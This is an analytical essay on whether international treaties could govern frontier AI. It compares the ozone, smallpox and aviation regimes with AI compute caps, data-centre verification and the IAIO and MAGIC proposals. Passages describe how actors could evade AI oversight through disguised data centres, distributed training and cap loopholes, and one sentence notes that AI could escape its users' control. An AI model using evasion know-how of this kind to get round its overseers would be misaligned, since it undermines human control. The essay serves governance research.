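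One explanation for why states comply with treaties is the way governments work. Officials have little time to reconsider a treaty whenever it becomes inconvenient, so ministries follow it as a matter of routine, and anyone who proposes breaking it has to persuade the rest. States also help to write the treaties they join, so the agencies most likely to obstruct an agreement have often shaped it. Before the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, the American position needed clearance from the Commerce and Energy departments, the EPA, NASA, the budget office and others.

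When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, lack of capacity or social and economic changes. They recommend technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, and more transparency. They consider sanctions expensive and hard to organise, doubt that they work, and object that only major powers can impose them on their own. Political scientists call this approach the *managerial school*.

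Downs and colleagues answered it three years later. They agree that states generally comply with their treaties, but they deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. In their analogy, a school board member counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds that an orchestra that rehearses little makes no more mistakes than one that rehearses often. She concludes that rehearsals waste money. But the first orchestra may have chosen easier music. States also choose their treaties, and they may comply without penalties because they avoid agreements that would need penalties to work.

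Judging a compliance record requires knowing how difficult the promises were to keep. Downs and colleagues call this the *depth of cooperation*, or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Members of the whaling convention, for example, kept fully to their quotas, according to Chayes and Chayes, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

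More ambitious treaties need stronger penalties because cheating on them is more profitable. Suppose a modest treaty is worth 10 a year to each member, and a member that cheats gains 10 once. The others can cancel that gain by suspending the treaty for a year. Now suppose a more ambitious treaty is worth 20 a year to each member, but cheating gains 100. The others have to suspend it for five years, and they also lose its benefits during that time.

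Downs and colleagues show the same pattern in a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods would deter cheating. If they agree to a cut of more than about 37%, even the threat of ending cooperation forever would not. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much each government values the future.

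The smallpox rules fit this argument closely. Most laboratories gave up, without any threat of punishment, a virus they no longer needed, but the two countries that wanted to keep it still have it.

The ozone treaty fits both theories. It required deep cuts and backed them with trade restrictions, as Downs and colleagues would recommend. But the parties have relied mostly on help and persuasion, even over CFC-11. Help and penalties probably work best together, since a government has more reason to accept help if it would lose market access by failing to comply. American aviation regulators combine the two in the same way.

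### Kyoto, biological weapons and nuclear weapons

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 followed the ozone treaty's pattern of a framework convention first and binding targets later. It committed richer countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level on average, but set no targets for developing countries, including China. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Canada, far from meeting its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving. Most of the countries that stayed in complied, some because Eastern European industry had collapsed after 1990 and others by buying credits. But the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by refusing a target for that period. The treaty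 also did not restrict trade with outsiders, and no company could offer a cheap replacement for fossil fuels. Sunstein, who compared Kyoto with Montreal, adds that Americans expected Kyoto to cost them far more than they would gain.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, attribute the failure to detect the Soviet weapons programme to this lack of verification and to reliance on states' own reports. Governments spent several years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. The American record also supports the complaint that treaties codify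 what states would do anyway, since President Nixon had ended the country's offensive programme in 1969. The convention has still helped to make these weapons illegitimate, and governments that build them do so in secret. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* suggests that the convention could provide a legal basis for screening orders of synthetic DNA, but predicts that states will have difficulty agreeing on new obligations.

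The Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the spread of a weapon that some governments badly wanted. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, five nuclear powers could keep their weapons while negotiating towards disarmament, and all other members promised not to acquire any. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty is only part of the reason the number is so low, because many countries also relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty has inspectors, who work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but they can only report violations to the Security Council, which decides on penalties.

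Iran's case shows how these parts of the nuclear regime depend on one another. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Security Council sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limits and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Inspections worked well enough to verify this agreement, but they could not keep its members in it. As Wasil and colleagues recount, the United States left in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, according to IAEA reports, but later began to abandon them. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

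Wasil and colleagues conclude from five security regimes that verification is essential, whereas Hoffman and colleagues found no link between oversight or transparency and success. These findings can be reconciled. Inspections achieve little if nobody acts on the results, and a statistical average across many treaties might reflect this. But a state that might be attacked with a hidden weapon is unlikely to give up its own unless it can check on its rivals. Even verification doesn't guarantee compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

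### What would a fair sample look like?

The three precedents show that international regulation doesn't always fail, but they are little evidence about whether it usually does, because people chose them for their success. They would be strong evidence if someone had picked them before knowing how they would turn out. If international regulation succeeded only one time in five, three cases picked at random would all succeed less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). A critic who cites only Kyoto and the Biological Weapons Convention makes the same mistake by choosing cases for their failure.

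A fair sample would have to include cases regardless of outcome, even attempts that never produced a treaty. It could cover every serious attempt since 1945 to restrict a dangerous technology internationally. A database of treaties would omit the United States' 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union refused. Researchers would then have to estimate what would have happened in each case without the rules. They would probably disagree about many of those estimates, and about which cases are similar enough to AI to count.

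In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) studied whether ambitious, specific goals without legal force change environmental policy. The best-known example of such a goal is the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They sorted nearly 700 agreements into 73 groups of related treaties and found such goals in eight groups, containing 80 treaties. The goals could possibly have changed policy in only two of these groups, on acid rain in Europe and on the ozone layer. Even there, they mostly encouraged governments that already wanted to act. Reluctant governments needed other reasons, such as new scientific results, changes in domestic politics, or outside inducements and pressure.

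These results suggest that the ozone treaty is unusual. They do not mean that all the other environmental treaties failed, because they concern non-binding goals. Governments can also abandon such goals easily. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, most recently on 27 January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

The three precedents' size and UN involvement are another sign that they are exceptions. Hoffman's team found weaker results for treaties negotiated through UN agencies or in large groups, perhaps because negotiators water down the terms until everyone can accept them. Poirier says that treaties among fewer than about five countries seem to do better. Yet governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol under a UN body with more than sixty countries present, and they run the smallpox and aviation rules through UN agencies with almost universal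 membership. Anyone who wants to copy these regimes needs to know why they didn't follow the usual pattern.

The three cases are also partial failures by some of their own standards. Feedstock emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery, and the Montreal Protocol does not control nitrous oxide, which also destroys ozone. The last smallpox stocks still exist decades after the WHO's experts wanted them destroyed. Flying remains far riskier in the countries with the weakest safety records.

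Whether such shortcomings amount to failure depends on what the rules are for. National laws against murder are broken every day, but people don't usually consider them failures. A single serious breach should count as failure only where it could do immense or irreversible harm. The world could absorb several years of illegal CFC-11 production, but one use of the Soviet Union's smallpox weapons could have undone the eradication of the disease.

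## Which conditions behind these successes hold for frontier AI?

Seven conditions seem to have helped the ozone, smallpox and aviation regimes succeed where they did. No regime met all seven, and the conditions each one lacked match its failures fairly well. For instance, the smallpox rules did not stop a Soviet weapons programme that outsiders could not see and that the Soviet military valued.

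| Condition | Ozone | Smallpox | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed and measurable harm | Partly in 1987, fully soon after | Yes | Yes | For some harms; experts dispute the worst |
| Affordable substitutes or cheap restraint | Yes, for most uses | Yes, for most laboratories | Yes, since airlines gain from safety | Uncertain |
| Few sources to control | Yes, a few large producers | Yes | Few manufacturers, many airlines | Few chip makers and large training runs; many copies once weights are public |
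| Breaches visible from outside | Yes, but slowly | No | Crashes yes; weak supervision only through audits | Large data centres yes; the work inside them no |
| A price for staying out | Yes, trade restrictions | Hardly any | Yes, lost routes | Possible, through chips |
| Low military value | Mostly | No | Rules cover only civil aircraft | No |
| Rules that change as fast as the technology | Yes | Not since scientists could synthesise viruses | Mostly | Not yet |

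Three successes cannot show that any of these conditions is essential, so the list is more useful for finding likely weak points in AI rules than for predicting whether the rules would succeed.

### Disagreement about the harm

Some harm from AI is already measurable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Researchers can also test for some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which the Chinese model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users.

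The dangers that might justify an AI treaty are harder to measure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that many leading figures in AI, in the United States and China, have signed a statement comparing the danger to nuclear war. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) calls this view "debated" but suggests that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or a clear experimental result might make it a consensus. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risk from past accidents and known failures. Advanced AI has no such record, and tests for dangerous abilities miss failures that nobody has thought of.

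Governments do not need complete scientific agreement before they act. Ministers signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. But they knew what to measure, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) attributes the treaty's success partly to its clearly defined scope. The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Officials can estimate it before training starts, but it is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. As Baker and colleagues point out, inspectors could confirm that a model stayed under a compute limit without learning whether the limit made anyone safer.

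The disagreement would return whenever the parties considered relaxing a limit. Finke examines asking a council of experts whether the danger has fallen far enough. A government might care more than the council about unemployment and less about a loss of human control, or it might be more willing to take risks. The ozone panels had an easier task because they could measure the chlorine in the stratosphere.

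### A few chip makers and many copies

Frontier AI depends on hardware that very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) traces the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the final step, joining them to the memory.

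Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their computing power from these companies. The need for electricity further limits where the largest data centers can be built. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of demand would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The United States and China could supply 30 gigawatts more easily.

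This concentration matters because compute still drives progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the most capable models improved mainly because developers used more compute, and that no developer is likely to keep a lead without rapidly growing access to chips. A regime that controlled a few suppliers could therefore influence nearly everyone trying to build a frontier model.

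The best counter-evidence comes from *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cyber capabilities, Epoch put the lag at six to seven months in October. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, cautions that such indices test models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use, so the true gap could differ.

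Only a few companies, most of them Chinese, train the leading open-weight models, just as only a few companies made most CFCs. Regulators could stop new releases by controlling those developers, but they could not recall models already released. If the rules covered only closed models, a dangerous ability could be freely available in an open model a few months after it first appeared in a closed one.

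### Why copying matters

A model's weights resemble the DNA sequence of the smallpox virus more than a vial of it, because weights and sequences are both information. Someone who steals a vial needs access to the freezer and leaves an empty space behind, but a thief can copy information without removing the original, so the owner may never notice. Destroying a vial also reduces the world's stock by one, while deleting one copy of a sequence or a set of weights leaves any other copies intact.

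The smallpox genome and an AI model's parameters are both easy to carry. The genome is about 186,000 letters long, roughly as many as in a short book. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

A viral sequence and a model's weights are both harmless by themselves. Skilled scientists have to turn the sequence into live virus, so governments can restrict laboratories and have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Someone has to run the weights on chips, so rules on large data centres could stop a thief from running a stolen model on a huge scale or training a stronger successor. But running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, and much less skill than making a virus. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within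 a year. Once a model can run on such a card, governments have almost no control over its use through hardware.

Smallpox officials had time to collect the vials before anyone could make the virus from its genetic sequence. For AI, the equivalent period ends when a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them. Security can prolong it, but perhaps not by much. Hatz describes research by the philosopher Toby Ord on how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Ord concludes that key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, even if security were as tight as it was at the project's Los Alamos laboratory.

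### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they give off so much heat. Epoch AI locates them partly by their enormous cooling equipment. The sites it tracks take 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of power, so outsiders can watch them grow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, compares the electricity use of a site with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. The transmission lines are visible in satellite images. A government might disguise such a site as an aluminium smelter, so the draft suggests inspectors may need to visit smelters too.

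Smaller sites look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten measure them in *H100-equivalents*, which express computing capacity as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
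| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

An automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also consider whether a government could hide a site. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners, and further research could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips are therefore possible, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

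Seeing a building does not reveal what its chips are calculating. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to find out:

- security features inside the chips, which could keep a record of their work
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use, combined with repeating part of the declared calculation to see whether it matches
- protected channels for whistleblowers
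- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

All six methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. States could start using the last three with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. Such a government could probably evade the first three until engineers solve several technical problems. For now, states can confirm that a large data centre exists and estimate its size, but they cannot reliably check whether a rival is obeying a rule about what it trains there.

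Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods keep improving. Models of that size are still tiny by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier training.

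New data centres are easier to detect than illegal CFC-11 emissions were, but small training runs are harder. Scientists needed about five years to report the emissions, whereas a satellite can photograph a data centre during construction. However, scientists could measure the accumulated CFC-11 anywhere in the world, while a small training run leaves no such global trace, so inspectors have to find the site itself.

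### A cap that loosens by itself

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap on training compute permits more capable models every year. If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years a run at the cap achieves as much as a run 9 times as large would have at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the multiple is 36. This multiple is the growth in *effective computation*.

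The table sets this growth beside the timetable of the ozone treaty, counting from its signing in 1987.

| Years since signing | What the ozone parties had done | Growth at 3 times a year | Growth at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Frozen CFCs at 1986 levels | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | Replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | Brought the phase-out forward | 243 | 7,776 |

The parties to the ozone treaty acted quickly by diplomatic standards, and delay mattered less for them than it would for AI regulators. A tonne of CFC-11 did as much harm in 1992 as in 1987, so the limits agreed in 1987 were still as strict five years later. A cap on AI training would have to fall to a third or a sixth of its level every year to stay equally strict.

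A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP on training compute would have prohibited GPT-4 but allowed Kimi K2.5, which scores higher on the capability index. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third as much. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

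Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6-fold, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works. Over two years, these estimates imply anything from no growth in effective computation to a 3,600-fold increase. Epoch AI thinks almost all the evidence points to fast progress, but says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

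Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure describes how quickly developers catch up with an ability someone has already demonstrated. *Secret Sauce* found that the computation needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period, while advances shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. A cap would therefore probably delay new abilities for longer than it delayed the spread of old ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend on scale and were much smaller in small training runs. Limiting the size of runs might therefore slow the gains themselves, although the smallest runs it studied were far below any proposed cap.

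A cap on training compute would slow the growth of effective computation even if efficiency gains weakened the cap over time. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, effective computation grows 15-fold a year, or 225-fold in two years. With training compute capped, it would grow ninefold in two years, from efficiency gains alone.

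The parties could revise the cap quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of ability with less computation than before. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. An AI treaty could also copy the Montreal Protocol's automatic cuts with a cap that falls every year by default, although that cap would be too strict if efficiency improved more slowly than expected.

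Lowering the cap makes cheating harder to detect. A training run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 1,100 in two years if efficiency improves threefold each year, or about 280 if it improves sixfold, assuming the run takes equally long. Satellites struggle to find sites of either size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of a regime do. They are more optimistic about tracking new chips from the factory, because inspectors could then follow each chip however small the site. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), controlling compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

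A cap on training also would not stop developers from improving a model's answers afterwards by letting it compute for longer on each problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes this as a loophole distinct from better training efficiency, because the developer reaches frontier performance without any further training. A regime would have to regulate some large-scale use as well.

### Could safer or narrower AI be a substitute?

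CFC substitutes succeeded because they kept refrigerators cold while doing much less damage to the ozone layer. A substitute for frontier AI would likewise have to do the useful work without having the dangerous abilities.

Specialised systems could possibly replace general models for some tasks. They can predict the weather or the shapes of proteins without being able to write software or carry out long plans. Under a cap, companies could also keep selling the general models they already have, and prices would still fall because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper so quickly. The main drawback would be a delay in the newest abilities, which is a much smaller loss than giving up AI.

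Customers pay for general AI systems largely because they can do many different jobs. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, for example if they specialise in designing viruses. The useful and dangerous abilities are often the same, since a model has to understand security flaws whether it repairs or exploits them. CFC manufacturers knew that chlorine was the problem, but nobody can identify and remove an equivalent part of a general model.

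Finke discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that comes closer to a true replacement. They want developers to extract the algorithms a model has learned and then prove mathematically that these meet safety requirements. If this worked for frontier systems, companies could keep the general abilities and remove some of the danger. The proposal is still a research agenda.

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, replacements for CFCs were not ready for general sale, and the treaty gave companies a reason to finish developing them. A credible limit on general AI models might similarly attract investment to narrower or provably safe ones. But chemical companies already had promising replacements in 1987, so a government that signed an AI treaty today would face a greater risk that no substitute would arrive.

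### Military and economic value

AI's military value is a serious obstacle to a treaty. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could be at a strategic disadvantage if it restrained itself while others did not. They report that lawmakers in the United States and China have both backed away from ambitious rules for fear of falling behind the other. Finke assumes that the United States leads by about seven months. A small lead may make the race more dangerous, according to one model that Hatz reviews. In that model, spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

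The Chicago Convention avoided this problem by covering only civil aircraft. Governments would find it harder to divide AI that way, because the same general model can help a company write software and help an army search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

The economic stakes are also far higher than they were for CFCs. In May 2026 Epoch AI put investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Much of that spending depends on the expectation that models will keep improving, so a cap on that improvement would threaten investors as well as developers.

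Still, governments have sometimes limited weapons they valued. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like. Baker and colleagues note that even rivals cooperated relatively quickly after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

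Unlike most weapons, AI could also escape its users' control. An army gains little from a system it cannot control, so a government that took this risk seriously would have a selfish reason for restraint. The strength of that reason depends on how strongly governments believe in the danger, and experts disagree about how serious it is.

### A price for staying out

Barrett credits the ozone treaty's success to trade restrictions that made staying out expensive. Restrictions on chip exports could serve the same purpose for AI. If the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all belonged to a regime, they could refuse to sell advanced chips, memory and chip-making machines to countries outside it. Most countries could not replace these supplies, so losing them would be at least as strong a threat as losing access to CFCs was.

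Threatening to withhold advanced chips from countries that don't join a treaty would work least well on China, whose membership matters most because it is the closest competitor to the United States. China's own industry, including Huawei, makes AI chips. The United States also already restricts exports of advanced chips to China and more than a dozen other countries, so it has less left to threaten them with. It could instead offer access as a reward for joining. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could verify how buyers used the chips, governments could replace blanket bans with narrower controls. Countries that want only to use AI would feel less pressure to join, because they can download open-weight models either way.

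Countries might also lose little by leaving an agreement. Finke assumes that a country that broke one would mainly suffer damage to its reputation, and recommends letting members withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice period is so short because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would want to stay ahead of an outsider that started building one.

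### Which case does AI resemble?

If the main danger lies in a few very large training runs, frontier AI most resembles the ozone case. A small number of companies supply the essential input, officials can count it, and members of an agreement can withhold it from non-members. Data centres on this scale are getting easier to see, since the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The resemblance is weakest on the availability of substitutes and on military value. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that limiting large runs is an imprecise way to reduce risk, because some of them may be safe.

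Aviation is the better precedent if the danger comes from products that millions of people use. Regulators could require evidence of safety before release, investigate incidents, and close large markets to companies from countries with weak supervision. People would keep the benefits of the products, and companies would gain from rules that increased customers' trust. This approach suits failures small and frequent enough to learn from. It also needs someone to be responsible for each system after release, as an airline is for its aircraft, and nobody has that role for a model that strangers have downloaded and modified.

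If the danger lies in weights that can be stolen, the closest precedent is smallpox as it is today rather than as it was in 1980. Guarding the known copies reduces accidents and theft but cannot stop anyone who already has the information. AI companies also have a harder task than the two smallpox laboratories, which can keep their samples locked in a freezer. A company that sells access to a model has to run copies of it in data centres every day.

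One model can fit all three descriptions in turn. A company may train it in a single giant data centre, sell access to it a few months later and then have its weights stolen. Each step gives regulators more people to supervise, and after the theft, they no longer know who those people are.

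## What have AI proposals and governments taken from the three cases?

Researchers have proposed AI institutions that borrow from all three regimes. Governments have mostly adopted the less demanding parts, such as scientific panels and a channel for reporting incidents. By December 2026 no treaty limited which models a company could train.

### A certificate for countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify governments instead of companies. Besides ICAO, their models are the International Maritime Organization, which audits how governments supervise shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The scheme would leave out military AI and work roughly like this:

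1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up national regulators and help other countries do the same.
2. A group of states founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with those regulators.
3. The IAIO checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them.
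5. They can also refuse to sell AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The standards could require licences for large training runs, for the companies that carry them out and for data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest possible thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP for models and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. Data centre operators would have to turn away unlicensed developers. A small country without enough experts could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, but would still have to punish violations itself.

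Suppose a developer in an uncertified country sells a model to an engineering firm, which uses it to design an engine. Certified countries would refuse to import the engine, which would give the firm a reason to buy its AI from a certified country and the developer a reason to press its government to qualify for certification.

The import ban would be hard to enforce because an engine looks the same whichever model helped to design it. In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that a similar ban, on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, was not feasible. Trager and colleagues point to certified timber, which auditors trace through every owner from forest to shop, and to methods of marking digital files. Both depend on records that a dishonest supplier could falsify. Refusing to export chips would be simpler because chips are physical goods that customs officers can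 see.

Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. Governments often leave it to others to punish a treaty violator, because doing so themselves would mean losing trade. Under this rule, a country that kept trading with uncertified states would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. But if one or two of the largest markets left, others might follow and the system could unravel.

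A government facing such a ban could challenge it at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trade law allows restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health, and has separate exceptions for national security. Trager and colleagues think their bans would probably be allowed if they followed agreed standards and reduced the danger. However, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) write in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that fear of a clash with WTO rules has led environmental negotiators to avoid trade measures. The ozone negotiators agreed their trade measures in 1987, eight years before the WTO existed.

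Secrecy is another difficulty. To write good standards, the IAIO would need to know how the best models work, and its staff could leak that knowledge or spy for their governments. The proposal therefore leaves national regulators to inspect their own countries' companies. This protects secrets but recreates the weakness in the certification of the 737 MAX, because every other country would have to trust the American regulator's judgement of American models. A government could also recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it, but other governments would then be less likely to accept it.

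As evidence that such bodies work, Trager and colleagues report that aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But better aircraft probably explain much of that improvement. They also report that 76% of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but they concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

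They wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit, and noted that delegates in Chicago had negotiated the aviation convention in about a month. Those delegates, however, could draw on 25 years of experience with common rules. The major powers also had similar interests in aviation safety, whereas Trager and colleagues expect them to disagree about AI.

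### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes confining advanced AI much as the WHO confined the smallpox virus. A single laboratory, run jointly by its member states, would train models above a set amount of compute, and a moratorium would bar everyone else from doing so. Member states would check on one another, deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules, and require cloud companies to refuse training runs above the limit.

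Hausenloy and colleagues want to intervene this early because they think a model could become dangerous during training, before anyone has tested it. Researchers at the laboratory would work under strict security, cut off from the internet. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and keep within limits. They would build a stronger model only after proving the current design safe. All members would share the benefits, which might at first be medical discoveries from specialised systems.

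The suggested limit is again 10²⁴ FLOP, but here it would trigger a ban instead of a licence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already used about 21 times as much compute to train GPT-4. The moratorium would therefore have stopped companies from training another GPT-4 or anything more powerful. Today it would also forbid repeating the training run for Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can already download. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the limit to need lowering as training becomes more efficient.

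The smallpox rules required much less of the United States and the Soviet Union, which each kept their own collection of the virus. MAGIC would require the United States and China to stop their own companies' most valuable work and rely on a shared laboratory, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. A version closer to the smallpox precedent would allow one laboratory in each country and let each side visit the other's. This would be easier to accept, but the two countries would still be competing on AI.

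A monopoly also has scientific drawbacks. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. They consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be harder to secure. Some safety research could itself be dangerous to publish. If the laboratory learned to get the same abilities from smaller models, for example, outsiders might use the method to make large models more powerful.

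They do not try to show that governments would agree to any of this. The closest historical attempt is the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China could suspect the same of a moratorium that began while American companies were ahead. Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that leaders seriously considered such radical plans between 1944 and 1951 because the bomb had created a sense of crisis. A severe AI incident might make leaders consider them again, but the period after 1945 ended without an agreement.

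### Scientific panels without a treaty

The ozone treaty's expert panels have the most obvious counterparts in AI. After a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, governments supported the *International AI Safety Report*, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. In it, more than a hundred experts summarise the evidence on what AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work, but make no policy recommendations.

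The UN has created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals and report once a year, and their remit excludes military AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the panel among recent UN measures, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss the panel's findings.

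The ozone panels were powerful because governments used their findings to tighten international limits. The AI scientists can't have the same effect because there are no international limits on AI to tighten. AI experts also depend on companies for information about unreleased models, while ozone scientists could measure the atmosphere themselves.

The panels may still give negotiators a shared account of the problem before there is a treaty, as the 1986 review of ozone science did. Having two AI assessments makes this harder, because a government that dislikes one can cite the other.

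### Central bodies and scattered ones

Cihon and colleagues used the history of other regimes to ask whether one global institution should govern AI. A central body can be more powerful and cheaper to deal with, especially for poor countries that cannot send experts to dozens of meetings. It can also identify conflicts between rules. For years nobody had authority over both the climate agreements and the ozone treaty, which was encouraging the switch to HFCs even though they are greenhouse gases.

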